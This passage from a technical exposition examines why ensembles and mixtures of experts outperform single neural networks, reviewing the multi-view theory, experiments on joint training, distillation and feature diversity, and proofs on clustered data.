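The $\omega_i$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the $\theta_i$. If $\phi(\omega,x) = \max(0,\langle\omega,x\rangle)$, the model is a two-layer ReLU network with the $\omega_i$ as its filters. The theorem concerns regression with more features than training examples, so the model can fit every label exactly. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

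As $D$ grows, this solution approaches a fixed function $h_\infty$. Dern and colleagues show that the average of infinitely many models of the same finite size also equals $h_\infty$, so an infinite ensemble of small models makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. With a fixed total of $LD$ features, the comparison is between $L$ models with $D$ features each and one model with all the features. Averaging $L$ independent models divides the variance by $L$. Making one model $L$ times wider has about the same effect, because its variance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features.

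In this account, the difference between a member and the average comes from the member's limited size. Distillation can't help, at least in this setting, because every member fits the training labels exactly. The ensemble's outputs on the training data are therefore the same as the labels, and a student would learn nothing new from them.

The sum of ten two-layer networks with $R$ filters per class is, apart from the scale of its output, one network with $10R$ filters per class. The theorem on single networks holds for up to $k$ filters, so within that range the multi-view theory predicts that the larger network will miss as many features as a small one.

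| Model | Prediction if members differ by random fluctuation | Prediction if members miss different features |
|---|---|---|
| Ten networks trained jointly as one | about as good as the ensemble | no better than one network |
| One much wider network | about as good as the ensemble | no better than one network |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | no better than one network | about as good as the ensemble |

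Allen-Zhu and Li also count the nearly equal accuracies of networks trained from different seeds (a standard deviation of 0.1 to 0.4 points on CIFAR-100) as evidence that variance reduction doesn't explain why ensembles do better. But two networks can each classify 76% of the images correctly and still disagree about many of them, so a small spread in accuracy doesn't show that the predictions vary little.

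### Training ten networks as one

In the first experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li started ten networks from separate random weights, averaged their outputs and trained the average as a single model. For the widest networks, they could fit only four to six copies into memory.

| Network, on CIFAR-100 | One network | Ensemble of ten | Joint training (copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% (10) |
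| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% (10) |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% (10) |
| ResNet-16-10 | 80.03% | 83.18% | 80.53% (6) |
| ResNet-22-10 | 81.17% | 84.33% | 81.59% (5) |
| ResNet-28-10 | 81.51% | 84.69% | 81.83% (4) |

The jointly trained model has the same form as the ensemble and could represent the same function, so the ensemble's advantage must come from how its members were trained, as the multi-view theory predicts. The theory also predicts that joint training will do about as well as training one network, but for the three narrower designs it did three or four points worse.

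The learning rate may explain part of this loss. The joint model averages the outputs of ten networks, so each network receives a tenth of the gradient it would receive alone, but Allen-Zhu and Li trained the joint model with the same algorithm and settings as a single network. This explanation would also fit the better results of joint models with fewer copies, although the networks in those models were also wider.

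Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, offer a more general explanation. They compared separate and joint training for eight network designs on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with three to ten members per ensemble. Joint training was worse every time, by between 4.2 and 13.6 points. Their explanation starts from the same kind of identity as the one for the Brier score:

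$$\text{loss of the ensemble} = \text{average loss of the members} - \text{diversity}.$$

For squared error, diversity is the average squared distance of the members' predictions from their mean. Separate training minimises only the members' average loss. Joint training minimises the average loss minus the diversity, so the members can be very poor as long as they differ enough. Suppose the correct value is 5 and two members both predict 5. If one shifts its predictions up by 10 and the other down by 10, the ensemble still predicts 5. Each member's squared error rises from 0 to 100, and so does the diversity. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The shifts cancel on the training data but may not cancel on new data.

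To test this, they trained ensembles on four regression datasets with the loss

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{average loss of the members} + \beta\cdot\text{loss of the ensemble},$$

which is separate training at $\beta=0$ and joint training at $\beta=1$. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity on the test data rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's own squared error. Around half of it came from constant shifts that cancelled out, since removing these from each member left the ensemble's predictions unchanged. Deleting some members at random also made jointly trained ensembles much worse, while most other ensembles barely suffered. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was larger after joint training.

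So joint training has a problem unrelated to missed features. This weakens the experiment as a test of the multi-view theory, because joint training of real networks could fail even if the ensemble members differed only by random fluctuation.

Zhang and Bottou (2022) ran a cleaner test in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*. They joined four ResNet-50 networks at the last internal layer, placed one linear classifier on top, which sums a score from each network, and trained everything together on ImageNet. As the multi-view theory predicts, this model was about as accurate as a single ResNet-50 (75.62% against 75.58%). When they trained the four networks separately and then fitted a linear classifier to their combined features, accuracy was 78.15%.

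### Models with fixed random features

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated the comparison with kernel models. Most used the gradient features of the kernel regime, and some trained only the last layer of a random network. The single-model figures are the best of ten runs.

| Model, on CIFAR-10 | One model | Ensemble of ten | Joint training | Distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet10-2, gradient features | 69.15% | 73.29% | 74.71% | 68.82% |
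| SimpleCNN-10-3, gradient features | 64.36% | 67.38% | 69.37% | 64.63% |
| ResNet-10-4, last layer only | 42.17% | 48.60% | 53.17% | 39.45% |

The results for kernel models are roughly the reverse of those for ordinary networks. Joint training beats the ensemble, and distillation gives little or no improvement. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that an ensemble of ten kernel models has ten different sets of features. Joint training can choose the best weights for all of them at once, whereas a distilled student has only its own set and can't acquire the others. Distillation works for ordinary networks because they can learn new features.

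The reversal is good evidence that kernel theory doesn't describe ensembles of trained networks. But the kernel models also gained three to six points from averaging, without learning any features. The gain from averaging ordinary networks is similar in size and could partly be of the same kind, so it isn't enough to show that the networks missed features. The comparison is also imperfect because the ordinary ResNets were much more accurate, at about 94% to 97% on CIFAR-10, and Allen-Zhu and Li used a different optimiser and image preprocessing for the kernel models.

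Dern and colleagues prove that ensembles and larger models are nearly equivalent when each model has more features than there are training examples and little or no penalty on large weights. For a small penalty $\lambda$, the predictions of an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model differ by at most a constant times $\lambda$. With fewer features than examples, the equivalence fails and averaging acts like a stronger penalty, which may explain why joint training beat the ensemble in the table. The gap was 1.4 points for the ResNet with gradient features and 4.6 points for the one that trained only its last layer, which has far fewer features. Their theory would lead us to expect a larger gap with fewer features, although it concerns regression and these models were classifiers.

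### Gaussian inputs

Allen-Zhu and Li used synthetic data with ten classes to test whether random seeds and a non-convex loss are enough to make averaging useful. If they were, ensembles should help on almost any data. They drew the inputs from a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians and labelled them with a small network hidden from the learner. The labelling network was linear, fully connected, residual or convolutional. Some versions had 10% of the labels flipped, and others had a margin between the classes. They chose the input dimension so that a single network would be about 60% to 80% accurate, then trained ten networks for each combination of data and design.

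Averaging networks gave almost no improvement. For Gaussian inputs with linear labels and no label noise, the best single network reached 80.3% accuracy and the best ensemble 79.6%. For labels from a three-layer convolutional residual network with a margin, the figures were 92.1% and 91.7%. Label noise made no clear difference, although averaging should help when each network fits the noise differently.

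The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ensembles because it uses the best of ten networks rather than the average one. Accuracy varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.5 to 1 point. The best of ten Gaussian values lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so an ensemble that only equals the best network may be about a point better than a typical member. On CIFAR-100 the same correction would be well under one point, while the ensembles gained three to five points, so the difference between the two kinds of data is real but smaller than it appears in the published table.

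The experiment supports the claim that the benefit of an ensemble depends on the structure of the data, but it doesn't identify which structure matters. Gaussian inputs lack redundant features, but they also differ from photographs in many other ways. The result is also consistent with the variance account, because averaging can't correct errors that all the members share, such as those caused by a training set too small to determine the labelling rule. A more specific test would add a second, redundant feature for each class to the Gaussian data and check whether the benefit appears.

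### Giving each network part of a layer

The fourth experiment tests for redundant features in real images. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each recording how strongly one filter responds at every position of the image. Allen-Zhu and Li took a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, froze its lower part and used the channels at an intermediate layer as input to new networks. They gave each new network only some of the channels, or averages over groups of channels, and trained eight networks for every setting. The table shows the results for a ResNet-28-2 with 64 channels at the chosen layer.

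| Input to each new network | One network | Ensemble of eight |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 channels | 76.12% | 79.63% |
| 16 of the 64 channels | 72.81% | 79.17% |
| 8 of the 64 channels | 69.21% | 78.20% |
| 8 averages of 8 channels each | 68.85% | 72.90% |

With an eighth of the channels, a single network lost about seven percentage points of accuracy, but the ensemble lost only 1.4. In a network with 320 channels at this layer, the single model's accuracy fell from 80.76% to 79.02%, while the ensemble's rose slightly, from 83.10% to 83.53%.

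In the last row, networks that received averaged channels were about as accurate individually as those that received eight separate ones, but combining them in an ensemble added only four points instead of nine, so they must have made more of the same mistakes. This suggests that separate channels contain different evidence for the same class, as in the multi-view theory, and that averaging the channels blurs some of this evidence for every member.

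According to the appendix, the eight new networks also used eight lower parts trained from different seeds, although the caption of the results describes a single shared one. If the lower parts differed, some of the ensemble's recovery could come from them and not from the different channels. But they wouldn't easily explain why averaged channels led to a smaller gain, since those networks would have had different lower parts too.

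The bigger limitation is that the networks differ because the experimenters gave them different inputs. Random forests, which average decision trees trained on different subsets of the input variables, rely on the same effect. The experiment therefore doesn't test the multi-view theory's further claim that networks with access to *all* the features learn different ones merely because their starting weights differ. The channels also come from a network already trained to recognise these classes, so they may be more redundant than the original pixels.

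### Ensembles against one larger network

Allen-Zhu and Li's own results raise a difficulty for the prediction that a wider network is no better. Their ensemble of ten ResNet-28-2 networks reached 81.13% accuracy on CIFAR-100, while a single ResNet-28-10, which is five times as wide, reached 81.51%. Averaging ten of the wide networks added another three percentage points, so the extra width had not provided all the benefit of averaging.

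Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with a single network four times as wide on CIFAR-10. The two had almost the same Brier score, 0.084. For each test image, the researchers measured how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on one ordinary ResNet-18. The correlation between the two improvements was 0.81, and it was still 0.76 on a new test set collected in the same way.

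Part of this correlation is automatic because both improvements are measured against the same ResNet-18. If that network is badly wrong on an image, almost any other model will look better. Abe and colleagues therefore compared pairs of ensembles and pairs of single networks with matching performance, and found similar correlations. The ensemble and the wide network were about as alike as two models of the same kind. This is evidence against the simplest version of the multi-view theory, in which a wide network should still fail on images that show the features it has not learned, while an ensemble should succeed.

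The variance account explains these results better. Dern and colleagues also tested small fully connected networks on a dataset of 12,000 house prices. Ensembles of networks with 256 neurons per layer had almost the same test error as single networks with the same total number of weights. We could still defend the multi-view theory by arguing that wide networks improve for reasons its two-layer model leaves out, but then an ensemble's gain in accuracy is poor evidence that single networks miss features, because something else can produce the same gain.

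Abe and colleagues found that ensembles were no more robust than single models of equal accuracy when the test images differed from the training images. Ensembles might have had an advantage because a model that has also learned headlights should cope better if wheels are visible in nearly all the training photographs but hidden in many of the new ones. The study used 137 single models trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 trained on ImageNet. For single models, accuracy on the original test set closely predicts accuracy on a shifted one, along a straight line. Ensembles fell on the same line, even when they combined different network designs.

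### Do different seeds learn different features?

Abe and colleagues measured the networks' final predictions, which may not reveal all the features the networks learned. Zhang and Bottou tested the features themselves. They trained up to ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different random seeds, removed their classifiers and joined the outputs of their last internal layers into one long list. They trained a new linear classifier on this list for a different task. If all the networks had learned equivalent features, the combined list would be no more useful than one network's features.

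The first new task in the table is iNaturalist 2018, which consists of photographs of plant and animal species.

| Source of the features | Weights (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 75.58% | 37.91% | 73.23% |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 93.9 | 77.58% | 37.34% | 72.65% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.46% | 38.71% | 74.81% |
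| Four networks trained jointly | 94 | 75.62% | 41.89% | 74.06% |
| Four networks trained separately | 94 | 78.15% | 46.55% | 78.19% |
| Ten networks trained separately | 235 | 78.36% | 49.65% | 79.61% |

On ImageNet, the widest single network was as good as ten separate ones, in agreement with Abe and colleagues, but on iNaturalist it was 11 points worse. The new classifier's larger number of inputs can't explain this gap, because four separate networks provide as many features as a single network four times as wide and were still almost eight points better. Networks with different seeds must therefore have learned different features, which is the most direct evidence for that part of the multi-view theory.

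It is weaker evidence for the rest of the theory. Zhang and Bottou stress that the extra features add little on the original task, whereas in the theorems they correct errors on new images from the same source. Networks with fixed random features would also contain different information, so the random starting weights could be another explanation. The difference between separate and joint training counts against that explanation, because the jointly trained networks also started from four sets of random weights.

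The two sets of results under shift are compatible because Abe and colleagues kept the original classifiers, while Zhang and Bottou trained new ones. A feature that the original task hardly needed can be important for distinguishing two species, but only if a new classifier gives it weight.

Zhang and Bottou also suggest that networks may lack redundant features because they learn them and then lose them, for example through weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. In the multi-view theory, by contrast, a network never learns the second feature because the gradient disappears. Zhang and Bottou trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without weight decay, then fitted a linear classifier for CIFAR-100 to the features from each run. Weight decay raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.41% to 94.89% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 49.68% to 29.17%. Allen-Zhu and Li's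 theorems allow a small amount of weight decay but don't require it, so they don't explain this large effect.

A later study, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026), found a similar advantage for separate networks. Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on small versions of the ImageNet pictures and tested their features on CIFAR-100. The combined features of ten networks, with about 110 million weights in total, gave 29.8% accuracy, while a single network four times as wide, with 181 million weights, gave 25.1%. Yunis also trained small language models on simple stories and measured their loss on Simple English Wikipedia. Six small models averaged did better there than one model three times as wide, although they were slightly worse on the stories. He trained no new classifier for this comparison, so the result is harder to reconcile with Abe and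 colleagues' finding that ensembles have no special robustness, though Abe and colleagues studied only images.

Networks that differ only in their random seeds evidently don't learn every useful feature. Yunis next trained the image networks one after another and penalised each for having internal responses similar to those of an earlier network. Their combined features reached 35.7% on CIFAR-100, six percentage points more than with random seeds alone. The same penalty did not improve the language models.

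There is less evidence about which features the networks learn. Allen-Zhu and Li published heat maps of the image regions that ten ResNet-34 networks relied on to recognise cars, and the regions differed between networks. The maps are a few selected examples, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

Shah and colleagues (2020) built an artificial dataset, also used by Yunis, in which the features are easy to identify. Each input combines a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car, or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Either half is enough to determine the class. Every network that Shah and colleagues trained on these inputs relied on the digit, whatever its seed, and ensembles didn't help. In the multi-view theory, a network has only a small chance of learning the weaker of two unequal features instead of the stronger, and here that chance seems to be practically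 zero.

Yunis showed that a network can learn the photographs if training blocks the easier solution. After each round of training, he identified the three strongest input directions of every weight matrix and prevented the next network from using them. Swapping the photographs of cars and trucks hardly changed the predictions in the first rounds, but in later rounds it made the network wrong on more than 60% of the inputs.

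## Clustered data: why a mixture of experts succeeds where one expert fails

In the ensemble theory, a single network could label every input correctly with the right weights, but training doesn't find them. In *Towards Understanding the Mixture-of-Experts Layer in Deep Learning* (the published version of their 2022 paper), Chen, Deng and colleagues study data on which a single sum-over-patches network fails whatever its weights. They prove that a mixture of such networks, trained by a form of gradient descent, labels almost all of this data correctly.

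### Features that count only in their own cluster

The inputs fall into $K$ clusters. Cluster $k$ has a label feature $v_k$, whose sign gives the label, and a marker $c_k$, which shows that an input belongs to the cluster. All these vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. To generate an input, choose a cluster $k$, a different cluster $k'$, a label $y = \pm 1$ and an unrelated random sign $\epsilon = \pm 1$. The input then consists of the following patches, in random order:

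- the signal patch $y\alpha v_k$;
- the marker patch $\beta c_k$;
- a patch of feature noise, $\epsilon\gamma v_{k'}$;
- $P-3$ patches of Gaussian noise, each with a typical length of $\sigma_p$.

The strengths $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are independent random numbers between two positive constants.

Suppose the task is to decide whether a review is favourable, and the reviews are in several languages. The language is the cluster, and common words such as "the" or "le" are its markers. We can use them to work out which vocabulary to look for, but not whether the reviewer liked the product. An English review may also quote a French word of praise or blame that is unrelated to the verdict, and that word is the feature noise. Chen and colleagues used sentiment data in English, French and Russian for one of their tests.

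The clustered model is difficult because its feature noise can be as strong as the signal. If the noise were always weaker, as it is in Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view examples, a linear classifier could add up all the label features to get $y\alpha + \epsilon\gamma$, which has the sign of $y$ whenever $\alpha > \gamma$. The problem is also easy within a known cluster, where a single filter along $v_k$ gives the label.

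### Four inputs that one expert can't all get right

Theorem 4.1 assumes that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have the same distribution. Any classifier of the form

$$F(x) = \sum_{p=1}^{P} f(x_p)$$

then has a test error of at least $1/8$. The function $f$ is arbitrary, so the bound holds for any activation and any number of filters. It would hold even if $f$ were a deep network, as long as it saw one patch at a time.

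The proof needs only four inputs. Take two clusters, 1 and 2, two strengths $a$ and $b$, a marker strength $\beta$ and a set of noise patches. Let $N$ be the sum of $f$ over those patches. In all four inputs, the feature noise has the opposite sign to the label.

| Input | Cluster | Label $y$ | Signal and feature noise | Signed output $yF(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $+1$ | $av_1,\ -bv_2$ | $f(av_1)+f(-bv_2)+f(\beta c_1)+N$ |
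| B | 1 | $-1$ | $-av_1,\ bv_2$ | $-f(-av_1)-f(bv_2)-f(\beta c_1)-N$ |
| C | 2 | $+1$ | $bv_2,\ -av_1$ | $f(bv_2)+f(-av_1)+f(\beta c_2)+N$ |
| D | 2 | $-1$ | $-bv_2,\ av_1$ | $-f(-bv_2)-f(av_1)-f(\beta c_2)-N$ |

A prediction is correct only if its signed output is positive. But every term in the last column appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the four signed outputs add up to zero. They can't all be positive, so the classifier gets at least one of the four inputs wrong.

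The four inputs are also equally likely if the signal and noise strengths have the same distribution, because A and B have signal strength $a$ and noise strength $b$, while C and D have these swapped. Every input with $\epsilon = -y$ belongs to exactly one such group of four, and these inputs make up half of the data, so the error is at least $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$.

Comparing the inputs in pairs also shows what goes wrong. A and D contain the same two label features but have opposite labels, so only the marker distinguishes them. To get both right, the classifier has to score $c_1$ above $c_2$. B and C also share their label features, but to get both of them right, it has to score $c_2$ above $c_1$. The marker has to change how another patch affects the label, but a sum-over-patches network can only add a fixed amount for the marker. This is a version of the XOR problem, the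 standard example of a rule that no sum of separate contributions can express.

### Averages, votes and networks whose patches interact

The theorem also applies to the average of several such networks' raw outputs, because that average is still a sum over patches. Chen and colleagues conclude that a simple ensemble of the experts may not help.

The theorem doesn't cover majority votes, however, and a vote can in fact solve the problem. Suppose that there are two clusters, all strengths are 1 and there are no noise patches, which leaves eight possible inputs. Consider three linear classifiers, each of which adds up $\langle w, x_p\rangle$ over the patches, with

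$$w_1 = 2v_1 + v_2 + 2c_2,\qquad w_2 = 2v_1 + v_2 - 2c_2,\qquad w_3 = v_1 + 2v_2 + 2c_1.$$

Each is right on seven of the eight inputs, so an error of exactly $1/8$ is possible. The first misclassifies an input of cluster 2 with label $-1$, the second an input of cluster 2 with label $+1$, and the third an input of cluster 1 with label $-1$. No two are wrong on the same input, so a majority vote is right on all eight. The average of their outputs is right on only five, fewer than any of the three alone.

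The theorem doesn't apply to a vote, because a vote takes the sign of each network's output before adding, which makes the result depend on several patches at once. It doesn't apply to averages of predicted probabilities either, for the same reason. However, these three classifiers were chosen by hand, and separately trained networks might all make the same mistakes.

A single network can also escape if its patches interact. Let $s = \sum_p x_p$ be the sum of the patches, and consider

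$$Q(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\langle c_k, s\rangle\langle v_k, s\rangle = \frac14\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\langle c_k+v_k,\, s\rangle^2 - \langle c_k-v_k,\, s\rangle^2\Big).$$

Without noise patches, only the input's own cluster contributes, and $Q(x) = y\alpha\beta$, which always has the right sign. The right-hand side is a two-layer network with a squared activation and $2K$ filters, so eight filters are enough for four clusters. This network differs from those in the theorem only by adding the patches before applying the activation rather than after.

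So the theorem applies to only one kind of expert, not to single networks in general. Near the output, deep convolutional networks often add up contributions from different positions too, but each contribution can depend on a large part of the image.

### How a mixture divides the clusters

A mixture solves the problem if the router's vector for expert $k$ is $\theta_k = c_k$ and expert $k$ has a filter along $v_k$. The router then sends each input to the expert for its cluster, and this expert doesn't respond to the feature noise because $v_{k'}$ is perpendicular to its filter. It is harder to explain how training finds such an arrangement, since the training data has no cluster labels and all the experts have the same design.

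In the mixture that Chen and colleagues analyse, each expert is a two-layer network with the activation $z^3$, and the router sends each input to one expert. The experts' filters start as small Gaussian vectors with standard deviation $\sigma_0$, while the router's vectors all start at zero. Theorem 4.2 requires

- a number of training examples $n$ at least proportional to the patch dimension $d$;
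- $M = \Theta(K\log K\,\log\log d)$ experts, with $\Theta(\log M\,\log\log d)$ filters each;
- a starting scale $\sigma_0$ between $d^{-1/3}$ and $d^{-0.01}$;
- a learning rate $\eta = \tilde{O}(\sigma_0)$ for the experts and a rate of order $M^2\eta$ for the router.

With probability approaching 1 as the problem grows, training then takes $\tilde{O}(1/\eta)$ steps to reach a mixture with zero training error and near-zero test error. The experts form $K$ non-empty groups, one per cluster. Each expert is accurate on its group's cluster, and the router sends almost every input to an expert in the group for that input's cluster.

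Memorisation plays little part in this, unlike in the model of Cao and colleagues, because the noise patches have roughly constant length, as the signal does, and there are at least about as many examples as dimensions.

#### Experts separate before the router has learned anything

Training starts with an exploration stage of about $\sqrt{\sigma_0}/\eta$ steps, in which the router chooses experts almost at random. At every step, the algorithm adds router noise, an independent random number between 0 and 1, to each expert's score for each example, and then picks the expert with the highest total. Since all the scores start at zero, every expert is at first equally likely to receive any example.

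Without this noise, even a lead of 0.001 in score would send an input to the leading expert every time. With the noise and eight experts, the same lead raises that expert's chance only from 12.5% to 12.6%. Chen and colleagues prove that if no score changes by more than $\delta$, no expert's chance changes by more than $M^2\delta$. They also show that the scores change by at most order $\sigma_0^{1.5}$ during exploration, so the routing stays nearly uniform.

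Meanwhile the experts start to learn. The slope of $z^3$ is $3z^2$, so an example that contains the relevant patch changes the overlaps of an expert's filter $w$ with the label features and the markers by the following amounts, leaving out the factors for the learning rate and the example's weight.

| Patch | Push on the overlap with its direction | Average over labels and signs |
|---|---|---|
| signal, $y\alpha v_k$ | $3\alpha^3\langle w, v_k\rangle^2$ | positive |
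| feature noise, $\epsilon\gamma v_{k'}$ | $3y\epsilon\gamma^3\langle w, v_{k'}\rangle^2$ | zero |
| marker, $\beta c_k$ | $3y\beta^3\langle w, c_k\rangle^2$ | zero |

The marker does not help an expert during exploration because it appears equally often with both labels. The feature noise cancels because its sign is random. Only the signal patches produce consistent growth, and an overlap $u = \langle w, v_k\rangle$ roughly follows $du/dt = Cu^2$. This is the growth law from the earlier sections with $q=3$, so small initial advantages again become large ones. Each expert first learns the label feature that had the largest overlap with one of its filters at initialisation.

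By the end of exploration, an expert that has learned $v_k$ makes almost no errors on cluster $k$, but its error on every other cluster is at least of order $1/K$. It misclassifies an input from another cluster when $v_k$ appears in that input as feature noise with the wrong sign, which happens with probability $1/(2(K-1))$, or one sixth for four clusters.

The random starting weights play the same role as in Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, but a mixture needs at least one expert for every cluster, which explains the number of experts in the theorem. By symmetry, each expert is equally likely to start closest to any of the $K$ label features, so it takes about $K\log K$ experts before every feature probably has at least one that starts closest to it.

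Chen and colleagues used four clusters and eight experts in their experiments. With those numbers, the starting weights leave at least one cluster without an expert about 38% of the time. Yet in one setting the mixture reached an average accuracy of 99.99% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.02 percentage points. Some experts must therefore have learned a cluster other than the one their starting weights favoured, or more than one cluster. In practice, training seems to work under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

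#### The router learns from differences between experts

The router can only learn once the experts differ. Let $m_i$ be the expert that processes example $i$ and $g_i$ the example's weight in the gradient. A gradient step changes the router's vector for expert $m$ by

$$\frac{\eta_r}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\; y_i f_{m_i}(x_i)\;\pi_{m_i}(x_i)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[m=m_i]-\pi_m(x_i)\big)\sum_{p=1}^{P}x_{i,p},$$

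where $\eta_r$ is the router's learning rate and $\mathbf{1}[m=m_i]$ is 1 if expert $m$ processed the example and 0 otherwise. While the routing is still uniform and the weights are nearly equal, we can average over the router noise. The factor in front of the patches of example $i$ is then proportional to

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\Big(y_i f_m(x_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} y_i f_j(x_i)\Big).$$

The vector $\theta_m$ therefore moves towards the patches of inputs on which expert $m$ does better than the average expert, and away from those on which it does worse. The factor $1/M^2$ is presumably why the router needs a learning rate $M^2$ times larger than the experts'.

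Suppose expert $m$ has learned $v_1$, so it does better than average on cluster 1, whatever the label. All inputs in that cluster contain $c_1$ with a positive sign, so their contributions to $\theta_m$ along $c_1$ add up. They contain $v_1$ with the sign of the label, so their contributions along $v_1$ cancel. A marker has the same sign for both labels, which is why the router learns it and the experts don't.

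*Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) contains a similar result for mixtures that blend all their experts' losses. When one expert has even a slightly lower loss than the others on a token (a small piece of the input), the gradient raises the router's score for that expert. The expert then trains more on such tokens, which tends to increase its advantage.

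This feedback helps experts to specialise, but it can also send most of the examples to a few of them. An expert that receives more examples normally gets a larger gradient, improves faster and so attracts still more examples. Chen and colleagues weaken the feedback by dividing each expert's gradient by its length. An expert with 100 examples then moves as far in one step as an expert with 4,000. Practitioners usually train with the Adam algorithm, which also evens out how fast different weights learn. The normalised gradient is a simpler substitute.

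Normalisation keeps the load balanced among experts in the same group long enough for the router to learn the markers. Chen and colleagues can't guarantee this balance for arbitrarily long training, so the theorem requires training to stop early. They suggest that a penalty for unequal loads, which is common in practice, would avoid the problem.

In one run with eight experts and 16,000 test inputs, each expert received about 2,000 inputs before training. After training, four experts each received all the inputs of one cluster, the other four received none, and accuracy was 100%. In another run, two experts shared most of one cluster and accuracy was 99.95%. Idle experts evidently do no harm on this data. *Guided by the Experts* (2025), which studies mixtures where several experts contribute to each output, describes a way to remove unused experts after feature learning. It also says that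 how the experts and router learn together when more than one expert is active is still an open question in general. Later proofs for other kinds of data, such as the one in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (2025), also have an exploration stage followed by a stage in which the router learns.

### Single networks and mixtures on synthetic data

Chen and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data with four clusters, patches of dimension 50, one noise patch per input and 16,000 training examples. Every mixture had eight experts with 16 filters each, or 128 filters in total. They compared the mixtures with single networks of 128 and 512 filters, and they also replaced the cubic activation with a linear one.

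The middle column below uses data with $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both uniform between 0.5 and 2, as Theorem 4.1 assumes, and $\sigma_p = 1$. The last column uses data with stronger feature noise ($\gamma$ uniform between 0.5 and 3) and Gaussian noise that is twice as strong.

| Model | Equally strong signal and feature noise | Stronger noise of both kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Single linear network, 128 filters | 74.81% | 60.59% |
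| Single linear network, 512 filters | 74.54% | 63.04% |
| Single cubic network, 128 filters | 72.69% | 72.29% |
| Single cubic network, 512 filters | 67.78% | 52.09% |
| Mixture of linear experts, 128 filters | 95.93% | 88.48% |
| Mixture of cubic experts, 128 filters | 99.99% | 98.09% |

The theorem caps a single network's accuracy at 87.5% on the data in the middle column, and none came close. If the linear network gives all four label features equal weight, it is right whenever the feature noise agrees with the label, and half the time when it doesn't. That makes 75%, almost exactly the measured accuracy, so equal weighting is a plausible explanation. The theorem doesn't explain the remaining gap to 87.5%. The gap could come from training, or from the varying strengths, which may make the bound unattainable.

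For the stronger noise, the theorem doesn't apply directly because $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have different distributions. But 60% of the inputs have a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2, and among these $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ have the same distribution. A single network must therefore misclassify at least $0.6/8 = 7.5\%$ of all inputs. The mixture of cubic experts misclassified about 2%.

Widening the single cubic network from 128 to 512 filters cut its accuracy on the noisier data from 72.29% to 52.09%, barely better than guessing. Theorem 4.1 only puts a ceiling on accuracy, however many filters the network has, so it doesn't predict this fall. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to overfitting, which is plausible because the wider network has 25,600 weights, up from 6,400 and more than the number of training examples. So the wide network probably fails both because it memorises noise and because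 it can't represent the answer. With the same number of filters, the mixture is much more accurate, so its advantage doesn't come from size, but it was compared only with networks whose patches can't interact.

### Why linear experts don't find the clusters

A mixture of linear experts could also label all the data correctly, with the same filters and router vectors as the solution above. In practice it did much better than any single network. On the data with equal strengths, it exceeded the 87.5% limit but still made hundreds of times as many mistakes as the mixture of cubic experts.

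Chen and colleagues checked how well the router had found the clusters by computing a dispatch entropy, which measures how mixed the clusters are among each expert's inputs. It is zero if every expert receives inputs from only one cluster, and $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ if every expert receives equal numbers of inputs from all four clusters. On the data with equal strengths, it was 0.008 for cubic experts and 1.16 for linear ones. In one run with linear experts, the busiest expert received 6,969 of the 16,000 test inputs, with between 1,480 and 1,976 from each cluster.

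The growth law explains why linear experts don't specialise at first. With a linear activation, the slope is 1 everywhere, so a signal patch pushes a filter's overlap with $v_k$ by $\alpha$, regardless of the overlap's current size. Every expert learns all $K$ label features at the same speed, and the small differences between their starting weights soon stop mattering. Having 16 filters doesn't help, because a sum of linear filters is itself a linear filter. If all the experts are equally good on every cluster, none does better than the average, so the router gets no signal for learning the markers.

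The update rules suggest that, with linear experts, the router instead learns to divide the inputs by label within a cluster, which does nothing to separate the clusters. Suppose that one linear expert happens to give $c_1$ a slightly positive weight, so that it favours the label $+1$ on cluster 1. It does better than average on that cluster's inputs with label $+1$, which contain $v_1$ with a positive sign, and worse on those with label $-1$. The router then learns to send it inputs with positive $v_1$. The expert now receives more examples of cluster 1 with label $+1$ than with label $-1$, so its weight on $c_1$ grows further. Cubic experts largely avoid this feedback loop because their response to a marker is the cube of a very small number.

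The measured weights fit this account. Each cubic expert quickly learned one label feature and almost no markers, while the router learned the matching markers. Linear experts learned several label features and markers at once, and their router sometimes responded more strongly to label features than to markers. A linear mixture can still become fairly accurate this way, because its experts apply different linear rules in different regions.

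Linear experts fail in a similar way to single networks in the multi-view theory. In both cases the right solution exists, but gradient descent doesn't reach it. A nonlinear activation lets the experts become different enough for the router to distinguish them. Chen and colleagues prove Theorem 4.2 only for a cubic activation.

### Rotated photographs

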